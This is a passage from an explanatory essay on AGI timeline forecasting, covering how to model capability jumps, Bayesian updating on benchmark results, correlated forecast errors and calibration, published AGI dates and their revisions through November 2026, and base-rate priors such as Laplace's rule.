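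A forecaster first has to define a jump, for example as a step worth more than a year of recent progress on a broad measure, or as a new method that solves long-term memory. Smaller steps don't need to be added separately if the forecast uses the trend since 2024. That trend already includes the arrival of reasoning models, so adding a chance of similar steps would count them twice.

The forecaster then needs three probabilities for the chosen date:

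- *g*, the chance that gradual progress reaches parity in every domain by then;
- *j*, the chance that a jump happens by then;
- *c*, the chance that such a jump, if it happens, leads to parity in every domain by then.

If the two routes are independent, the chance of AGI is 1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *jc*). The chance is somewhat lower if the same factors speed up gradual progress and make a jump more likely, because the two routes would then tend to succeed in the same cases.

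Ajeya Cotra's forecasts from January 2026 show why *j* and *c* should be separate. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave a 5% chance that an AI would be better than the top human expert in every field by then. She saw automated research as the main path to such an AI, so she thought that even if research were automated, there was only about a 50% chance that the AI would follow by the end of the year.

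No base rate gives a definite value for *j*. The AI Impacts rate of 0.1% a year is for jumps worth at least a century of progress, and much smaller ones would be enough here. A 1.4% chance of a jump at every new record would be too high, because records are broken every few months. In the table, *j* is 2% a year, purely as an illustration, and *c* rises with the time available after a jump.

| Years ahead | Gradual route (*g*) | Jump (*j*) | Parity after a jump (*c*) | Total | Share of the total that the jump adds |
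|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 25% | 1.5% | One-third |
| 3 | 10% | 6% | 50% | 12.7% | About one-fifth |
| 10 | 60% | 18% | 75% | 65% | About one-twelfth |

With these inputs, a forecast that ignored jumps would be a third too low over one year but only slightly too low over ten. Doubling *j* would raise the one-year forecast from 1.5% to 2% and the ten-year forecast from 65% to about 71%.

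## What one surprising year should change in a forecast

A forecaster who has assigned probabilities to gradual progress and to a jump has reason to check them whenever new results arrive. A surprising result may call for a new median, a wider interval, or a different forecasting model to produce both. These revisions can conflict, so it helps to know what kind of evidence supports each.

### Median, interval or model

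In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks would be at the end of the year. The record was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. She set her median at 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. METR then estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

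If the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was right, Cotra had to raise her median. Even at the slowest trend in METR's January report, a doubling every 196.5 days, 12 hours in late February would grow to about 35 by the end of December. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the same rate 5.3 hours would grow to only about 15. Cotra therefore also looked at individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

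Cotra also questioned the forecasting model, because METR's measure is based on one person working alone. A team can split a month-long project into pieces more easily than a one-hour task. If agents can do the same, one that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply. She doubted that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly might take two months. The possibility still made the year-end horizon very hard to bound, which is a reason for a much wider interval.

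Cotra kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. Other forecasters had told her it seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again.

As a rough rule, a forecaster should change her median after a run of misses on the same side and widen her intervals after frequent misses on both sides. She needs a new model when a result was nearly impossible under every hypothesis she considered, or when she learns that the quantity doesn't behave as she assumed. Todd had misread how benchmark scores climb and had often chosen a value between a slow trend and a fast one. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Adding ten points to every forecast would have been quicker, but the results would have been too high for any test close to saturation.

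A new forecasting model doesn't have to change the median date. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project had improved its forecasting model and its evidence. Its predicted dates became only slightly earlier, but it felt somewhat more confident in them.

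Some surprises call for little revision. The best score on SWE-bench Verified ended 2025 seven points below the median forecast in AI Digest's survey. Epoch AI's reviewer could not fully explain the gap and thought it might be chance. He didn't think forecasters as a group should change much because of it, although individuals whose forecasts were further off might need to.

### A Bayesian update on the pace of progress

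A forecaster who can state her hypotheses in advance can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to revise her forecast. After an observation, she updates her odds of one hypothesis against another by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes a convenient example. The two hypotheses are the rates that Epoch AI found before and after April 2024, about 8 and 15 points a year. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 wasn't sure which pace would hold for the next year. She assumed that a single year's rise would vary around either value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. GPT-5 scored 150 that month, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a rise of 16 points in roughly a year. Then

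ln(likelihood ratio) = [(16 − 8)² − (16 − 15)²] / (2 × 4²) = 63/32 ≈ 1.97.

The likelihood ratio is e^1.97, or about 7, in favour of the faster pace. If the forecaster started with even odds, she should now give the faster pace a probability of about 88%, which raises her expected gain for the following year from 11.5 points to 14.1. If she started at 20%, she should now give it about 64%.

Her interval also narrows slightly. Her forecast's standard deviation was 5.3 points at the start, because she was unsure about both the pace and the year-to-year variation, and it is now 4.6. An unexpected result widens a forecast only if it makes the forecaster doubt her assumptions.

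The most important assumption here is the spread of 4 points.

| Assumed spread (points) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the faster pace, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 2,600 | 99.96% |
| 3 | 33 | 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 88% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 62% |

A forecaster can nearly settle the question with one year of data if the spread is 2 points, but learns little if it is 8. Margins of error on the scores suggest that 2 is too small. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 140.9 to 143.7 for OpenAI's o1 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Measurement errors of that size alone would give the difference between two scores a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Real progress adds more variation, because companies release models irregularly and one release can raise the record by several points. A spread of 4 is a reasonable guess, but the index covers too few years to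 confirm it.

Almost 13 months passed between the two models, and allowing for the extra month lowers the likelihood ratio to between 5 and 6. Epoch AI has also published another pair of rates, 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for the record since the first reasoning models. Using these rates would raise the ratio to about 20.

The example also counts some evidence twice. Epoch AI estimated the faster pace from data up to December 2025, so the first few months of the forecaster's year are used both to form the hypothesis and to test it. Starting from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 points in November 2025 avoids most of the overlap. The record rose by 12 points over the next nine and a half months, which gives a likelihood ratio of less than 3 with the same spread.

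An observation doesn't help a forecaster choose between hypotheses that make it equally likely. If the recent pace is temporary, as *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues for time horizons, the ECI record might rise by 15 points a year for a while and then slow down. A rise of 16 points in one year is just as likely under this hypothesis as under a lasting pace of 15 points a year, so it shouldn't change the forecaster's odds between the two.

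Bayes' rule also can't supply a hypothesis the forecaster left out. If the record had risen by 30 points, that rise would have been more than 3,000 times as likely at a pace of 15 as at a pace of 8. But even at the faster pace, a rise that large had only about one chance in 11,000. She would then have needed to look for a third explanation, such as a new method or an error in the index, before trusting the pace of 15.

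### Why ten misses are not ten pieces of evidence

A forecaster who finds ten of her forecasts too low can multiply the ten likelihood ratios together only if the questions are independent under each hypothesis. Questions about AI rarely are, since one unexpectedly good model can break ten records in a week.

If every pair of *n* questions has the same correlation, *ρ*, their average varies as much as the average of

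*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent ones (10/6.4). Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 1.7 in this case. Lower correlations make a large difference: ten questions are worth 2.7 at a correlation of 0.3 and 5.3 at 0.1.

The relevant correlation is between the forecaster's errors, not between models' scores, and nobody has measured it well.

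The 2022 tournament shows how much correlation between questions matters. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to what happened on all four AI questions. The ratio of the two groups' probabilities, calculated from the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, was 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the olympiad gold medal. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If the correlation was 0.6, the four questions provide only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, and scaling the logarithm of 65 by 1.4/4 gives about 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, that correlation lowers the probability of the experts' view from 98% to 80%.

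Scaling the evidence this way is an approximation, because the formula is exact only for the variance of an average, and the tournament's figures are probabilities of separate events. A more careful calculation links the four events through normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example of ten cognitive domains. Comparing the probabilities that each group's forecasts then imply for all four outcomes together gives a ratio of about 6 to 1. If the events were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, the gold medal, and the ratio would be 3.7 to 1. The four questions therefore favour the experts, but by far less than 65 to 1 if the events are strongly correlated.

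Epoch AI points out that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, a few months after growth in the ECI did, and calls the two findings consistent. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the findings may not corroborate each other. Benchmark designers choose tasks in response to what current models can do, so the same measurement quirk could produce both speed-ups. A forecaster looking for more evidence of a speed-up would learn more from a different kind of measure, such as revenue, than from another benchmark.

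### When intervals are too narrow

Well-calibrated 90% intervals miss one time in ten, so a single miss is no cause for alarm. Across ten independent questions, the chance of three or more misses is only 7%, so a forecaster with that record should suspect that her intervals are too narrow. But that many misses is more common when the questions are correlated, even with well-calibrated intervals.

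| Misses out of ten 90% intervals | Chance if independent | Chance if the correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 43% |
| At least three | 7% | 13% |
| At least five | 0.2% | 5% |

Correlation also raises the chance of a perfect record from 35% to 57%. A forecaster may therefore look well calibrated for several years and then miss on half of her questions in a single year, nearly always in the same direction. Misses spread over several years are better evidence of overconfidence than the same number in one year.

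Five questions are even weaker evidence. Todd scored five of his formal forecasts in October 2026. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. A calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five independent questions about 26% of the time if those were 80% intervals, and about 8% of the time if they were 90% intervals.

Overconfidence is sometimes detectable before any question resolves. In November 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, published a questionnaire, *You should forecast the future of AI*, on his website. Its 30 questions about 2027 and 2030 ranged from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. For numerical questions, he asked for 90% intervals instead of single figures.

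One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Someone with no idea could have answered "0% to 100%", but Carlini reported in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) that the answers were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall inside more than half of them. Calibrated forecasters can all miss on a single question through bad luck, but here no outcome could have given the group a good result, and Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions. He thought it affected both people who expect AGI soon and people who dismiss language models as a fad.

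Readers of a personal website aren't a representative sample of forecasters. In AI Digest's survey, the forecast intervals for benchmarks were about the right width on average, so not every group is this overconfident.

How much wider the intervals should be depends on where the misses fall. If 90% intervals contain only half of the outcomes, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecasts, the intervals need to be about 2.4 times as wide (1.645/0.674). If nearly all the misses are outcomes above the interval, raising the median may fix much of the problem with less widening.

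### Surprises that a forecaster expects

If a forecaster has missed low for several years and expects to miss low again, she should raise her forecast now. For example, if she predicts a score of 60% but thinks there is an 80% chance that the real score will be higher, her median is above 60%.

Pruss (2023) proves that someone who follows Bayes' rule can't be certain that her probability for a claim will be higher after the next piece of evidence. Her current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* likewise argues that nobody can plan to gather evidence that will, on average, shift her beliefs in a chosen direction.

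Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of AGI by some date. She thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's models will beat her expectations, in which case she would raise her forecast to 15%. Otherwise, she would lower it to 5%. Her average forecast next year would then be 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5%, or 13%, so her forecast should already be 13%. Even if she would lower it to 0% in the second case, the average would still be 12%.

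Carlsmith (2023) describes making this kind of mistake in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had published a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI agents would exist by then. These figures implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% if such agents appeared. He realised he would be much more worried than that, so the 5% was already too low.

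Carlsmith also says that a forecaster should never see more than a 1/*x* chance that her probability will grow *x*-fold. Someone who gives AGI a 2% chance within a few years should think it at most 10% likely that she will ever give it 20%. A sceptic who can easily imagine being convinced by next year's models has probably set her current probability too low.

A forecast can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other, as long as rare large changes balance frequent small ones. Pruss uses the philosopher Alan Hájek's example of a cable installer who will arrive at a random time between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. The chance of an afternoon visit starts at 50%. There is a 7/8 chance that he won't have come by 9 a.m., in which case the chance of an afternoon visit rises to 57% (4/7). If he has come, it drops to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cases still average 50%.

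The forecast probability that an event will happen by a fixed deadline usually falls as time passes without the event. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within four years, with the same chance each year. If the first year passes without AGI, the probability for the remaining three is about 15%. The forecaster can be about 95% sure in advance of making that cut, because in the other 5% of cases AGI arrives and the probability goes to 100%. A steady drift in one direction therefore doesn't prove that forecasters are ignoring evidence.

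Repeated surveys can help distinguish sensible drift from slow learning. The Forecasting Research Institute's eighth survey of its expert panel was the first to repeat a question from the initial survey, about AI's effect on society by 2040. One revision can't show a pattern, but if forecasts on a question without an approaching deadline kept rising over many surveys, that would suggest panelists keep reacting to news they could have expected.

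#### Correcting too much

A forecaster can also overcorrect for past errors. In AI Digest's survey, earlier respondents predicted far too little progress on FrontierMath, and those who had seen o3's score predicted too much. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of predictions on a rationalist forum, found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI progress. Its sample is biased, since people who make striking short-range predictions tend to expect impressive AI. A forecaster who had learned only from those predictions would have lowered her FrontierMath forecast for 2026 when she should have raised it. The safest guide is the record of forecasts made the same way as her own.

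Statisticians usually correct for only part of an average past error, because some of it is luck. If lasting biases have a typical size of *τ* and single errors have a typical luck component of *σ*, the best share to correct is

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*),

where *n* is the effective number of questions. As an illustration, let *τ* and *σ* be equal and let past forecasts have been 10 points too low on average. Ten independent questions would justify adding about 9 points. If the luck in those ten questions had a correlation of 0.6, they would justify adding only about 6.

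Large swings back and forth are another sign of overreaction. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay considered someone who expects her probability to go from 20% to 30% and back again ten times. By the averaging rule, each rise has at most a two-in-three chance and each fall at most seven in eight, so the whole sequence has at most about a 0.5% chance. A forecaster whose AGI estimate rises with every model release and falls again between releases is giving each release too much weight.

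### What carries over to AGI dates

A surprising year on benchmarks should change an AGI forecast only to the extent that the results are more or less likely if AGI comes early than if it comes late. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of AGI by some date, then sees a result that is twice as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Her forecast should rise to 33%. If the result is only 1.2 times as likely, her forecast should rise to 23%.

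In AI Digest's survey, people with short and long timelines scored about equally well, which suggests that the likelihood ratio for a year of benchmark scores is close to 1. According to Epoch AI's reviewer, someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still put AGI decades away because she doesn't think benchmarks measure much of what AGI needs. The reviewer sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean, high scores won't settle their disagreement.

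In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run skill may still help with long-run questions. The groups differed little in accuracy, so luck may have produced much of the difference in individual scores, which would weaken any correlation. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. The long-run estimates were also about disasters by 2100, and someone can expect AGI soon without expecting a disaster.

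*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems that might have experiences of their own, found a similar result when it scored respondents on how well they predicted the answers of their own expert group. Of about 50 correlations between these scores and respondents' other answers, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. This is weaker evidence than the tournament's, because someone can predict colleagues' opinions well just by guessing who took the survey.

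The answer to a short-term question may barely narrow a long-run disagreement, even if the question was chosen to settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger looked for such questions. The two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points. The institute expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found to narrow that gap by only about one point. That figure is an average over the possible answers, so an unlikely answer could still change some people's estimates much more.

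In August 2026, AI was reaching Cotra's milestones faster than she had predicted, but she didn't think she should mechanically raise her odds of extreme milestones, such as the automation of AI research, because her easily specified tasks favoured AI. Planned Obsolescence also notes that several forecasters she respects had told her in January that her predictions were probably somewhat too bullish. Fast progress on the tasks may therefore have supported her already high odds without requiring her to raise them.

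The best argument against her position is that forecasters have repeatedly made the same kind of error. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in 2021, the tournament's participants did so in 2022, and LEAP's experts did so in 2025. These were different people in different years, so their misses are less closely related than four misses in one tournament. The later groups could also have learned from the earlier results. If people generally underestimate how quickly money and research turn into new abilities, their AGI dates probably contain the same error.

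That argument has some force, but forecasts have erred in both directions. Cotra herself overestimated progress on most benchmarks in 2025, and the 69 Metaculus questions showed no overall bias. The misses also come from tasks with clear answers, so they are good evidence that AI will keep improving quickly on such tasks but weaker evidence about long-term memory.

Suppose a forecaster thought AGI was ten years away and now believes progress is 40% faster than she had assumed. If all the remaining work speeds up by that much, the wait falls to about seven years. But if six of the ten years depend on finding a way for AI to learn from experience, and faster progress on benchmarks doesn't help with that, the wait falls only to about nine. A smaller surprise in long-term memory could therefore justify a larger change to her AGI date than another near-perfect score on a mathematics test. An example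 would be a system that learned a job over several months as well as a new employee does.

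## Published dates and the yearly probabilities they imply

The most recently published dates for AI that matches people range from 2027 to about 2050, and few of them refer to the same event. Several of these forecasts date from November 2026. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen, gave his forecast to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave his in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027* (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

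| Who was asked | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts | Published June 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | Published June 2026 | The same | If before 2100, median 2047 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | 2042 |
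| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes four set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "General" AI, which passes harder tests | October 2032 |
| Six members of the AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
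| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues, like Christiano, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. LEAP's members answered before the evidence that changed many forecasters' views in November, so their dates may be outdated.

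Company leaders often forecast something narrower than parity with people in every domain. In January 2026, Amodei said the industry was six to twelve months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer (2026). The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, uses the phrase "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can turn it into a probability or check later whether it came true.

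### How the dates have moved

Researchers' forecasts have moved earlier. AI Impacts' respondents put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2061 in a survey published in 2017, at 2047 in 2023 and at 2042 in 2024.

Superforecasters also seem to expect AGI sooner than they did. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and its experts gave 45.5%. If LEAP's superforecasters share the LEAP experts' 80% chance of AGI before 2100, they now see a 40% chance by 2047. LEAP's experts see a 40% chance by 2050, slightly less than the tournament's experts did. The comparison is rough because the two exercises asked different people about different events, and no more than 15 experts answered the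 Bostrom question. Still, it suggests that superforecasters have moved most of the way to the experts' view.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later until the end of 2025 and has moved them earlier since.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | The same | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's revised timeline | "Around 2030" |
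| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All six authors' forecast for a superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* was published, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The new model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The dates then began to move earlier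 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The rows describe different milestones, so the swing looks larger in the table than it was. But the project lowered its estimate of the speed-up in December 2025, and eleven months later a change in that same estimate moved its dates earlier.

### The Metaculus date that moved later

In August 2025, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in April 2027. By July 2026, they expected it in August 2028. The expected date slipped by 16 months over those 11 months, while AI systems were beating forecasts on one benchmark after another. Hadshar reports that the forecast in October 2022 was also 2028, so the expected year was the same after nearly four years of progress. Over the same period, the forecast for the harder question moved from 2040 to 2032.

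Much of the recent slip could come from the passage of time. The median was about 20 months away in August 2025 and about 25 months away in July 2026, so the date slipped by about 16 months. If users had given the event the same chance of happening in each month it hadn't yet happened, the date would have slipped by 11 months because 11 months passed without it. The other five months need another explanation. But it is odd that the wait didn't shrink, since models are plainly improving.

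The wording of the question probably explains most of this. Someone has to put one system through all four tests, or its developer has to vouch for it, and a company gains little from either. So a user who thinks today's models could pass might still choose 2028. But the wording didn't change during those 11 months, so it can explain a later date only if users came to expect a stricter reading or a longer wait for someone to run the tests.

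Untested abilities have a similar effect. No widely followed benchmark tracks the Turing test or *Montezuma's Revenge* under the question's conditions, so a record score on FrontierMath gives users little evidence about either. This matters more for the harder question, which covers more abilities.

A change in who answers could easily produce a five-month shift. The 2022 tournament had a question about "advanced AI", which Hadshar rates as easier than Metaculus's harder question because it has only some of the same criteria. Superforecasters still gave 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, at a time when Metaculus users gave 2040 for the harder event. The two groups of practised forecasters were thus at least 20 years apart. Checking whether this explains the shift would require the individual forecasts behind both recent dates.

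Metaculus users may also have been too optimistic in August 2025. That month, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) described earlier arguments, which Greenblatt had found fairly compelling, for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. Progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than the historical rate. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later in December, which is consistent with correcting earlier optimism. But the project had moved its dates earlier again by spring, and Metaculus users had not done so by July, so such a correction is at best part of the explanation.

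### The November revisions

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

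They therefore looked for what was wrong with their model, reached no firm answer, and tried several simpler ones. They were forecasting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
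| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the four methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four rely on data from Anthropic and two start from METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, several of these dates are too early.

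Eli Lifland's median for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano, who argued in 2018 that there would be years of obvious warning, now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three. In December 2025, Patel dismissed the idea that automated researchers would find the missing method of learning. In November 2026, he explained why he expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*), though he still thinks models' weak ability to learn limits what they can do at work.

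Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation, which assumes the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. This is not her median forecast. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI published richer data later that month and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Either Anthropic is unusual or one of the two estimates is misleading.

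Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he says that people are revising their forecasts too quickly. His best argument is that METR's report covers only AI research. People who forecast late dates mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because other fields may need data that is slow to collect. The report has no evidence on that step, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

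Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration AI caused. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the source of the speed-up. Tadepalli replies that METR ruled out only the computing power used to train models, not the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would give them more computing power for experiments. In one model he cites, doubling that supply relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

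Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to working about 1.3 times as fast. That is far below a sevenfold gain, though it may understate AI's total effect because it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

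Other forecasters revised their forecasts less. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks many of the people now revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep improving itself for long on a fixed supply of chips and data.

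Erdil earlier argued for a wait of several decades, but his median is now 2040. Like the typical LEAP expert and superforecaster, he still expects a wait of more than a decade. Despite this late date, he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### From a date to a chance per year

To compare forecasts with different horizons, we can ask what constant chance per year would produce each one. If the probability of an event within *t* years is *P*, the yearly chance is

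*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*t*).

For LEAP's experts, a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 implies a probability of 1 − 0.6^(1/24), or about 2%, a year over 24 years. Treating their conditional median as unconditional would raise the yearly probability to almost 3%.

| Forecast | Probability | Years | Constant chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts, AGI | 40% | 24 | 2% |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 50% | 17.5 | 4% |
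| Erdil, full automation | 50% | 13.5 | 5% |
| Metaculus, general AI | 50% | 6.2 | 10% |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 50% | 2.1 | 28% |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI better than top experts | 35% to 65% | 1.1 | 31% to 60% |
| Christiano, superintelligence | 33% | 1 | 33% |

A constant yearly probability makes sense for events that give no sign of approaching, such as the decay of an atom. An atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay tomorrow than it was on any earlier day. AI progress is different because people can measure some of it. If AI systems are clearly far from matching people in every cognitive domain, the probability for next year should be low, and it should rise as they get closer.

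The difference is greatest in the near term. Suppose a forecaster's median for general AI is 6.2 years away, like that of Metaculus users, and her quartiles are about four and ten years away. If her probability follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of time, she gives the first year a chance of about 0.4%. Assuming general AI hasn't already arrived when each year begins, she gives the third year about 10% and the sixth 16%. The constant-rate version has the same median but gives 10% every year, more than 20 times her figure for the first year. It would therefore be wrong to quote 10% as Metaculus users' forecast for 2027.

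The tournament's participants didn't assume a constant rate either. They estimated the probability that by 2030, 2050 and 2100 Bostrom would say that AGI exists. Their answers imply the following average yearly chances that he would say so, if he hadn't already.

| Period | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 2.3% | 2.5% |

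Superforecasters expected the yearly chance to rise about twentyfold. But such answers depend partly on how the question is worded. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound economic change. That is lower than the 20.5% for Bostrom stating by 2050 that AGI exists, although one might expect him to say so once such AI existed.

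The LEAP experts' median forecasts fit a constant yearly rate well. At 2.1% a year, the chance of AGI before 2100 would be 79%, and their median answer was 80%. The experts may not expect a constant rate themselves, because the median answers to two questions can describe a curve that no panelist believes.

### Priors from outside the field

Some forecasters start with a probability that ignores the details of current systems. Laplace's rule of succession is the simplest way to get one. After *n* trials with *s* successes, it gives the next trial a chance of

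(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Researchers founded the field of AI at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956. If each year since then counts as a failed trial, there have been 70 failures, and the chance for the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. The chance over the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. This is less than ten times 1.4% because the yearly chance falls a little with each further failure.

Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, which is clearly too high here. Using it, the researchers at Dartmouth would have estimated a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 98.6% chance (70/71) within 70 years.

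Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which he published with Open Philanthropy in 2021, address this fault. They use a small amount of information, such as how often ambitious research projects succeed, to choose a more sensible chance for the first trial, but no information about how close AI now is to AGI. If the chance for the first trial is 1/*m*, the chance after *n* failures is

1 / (*m* + *n*).

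Laplace's rule is the case where *m* is 2. If *m* is instead 300, the chance for the next year is 1/370, or about 0.3%, and the chance for the next ten years is 2.6%. Under that prior, the chance in 1956 of AGI arriving by now would have been 19%, which is much easier to reconcile with the fact that it hasn't arrived.

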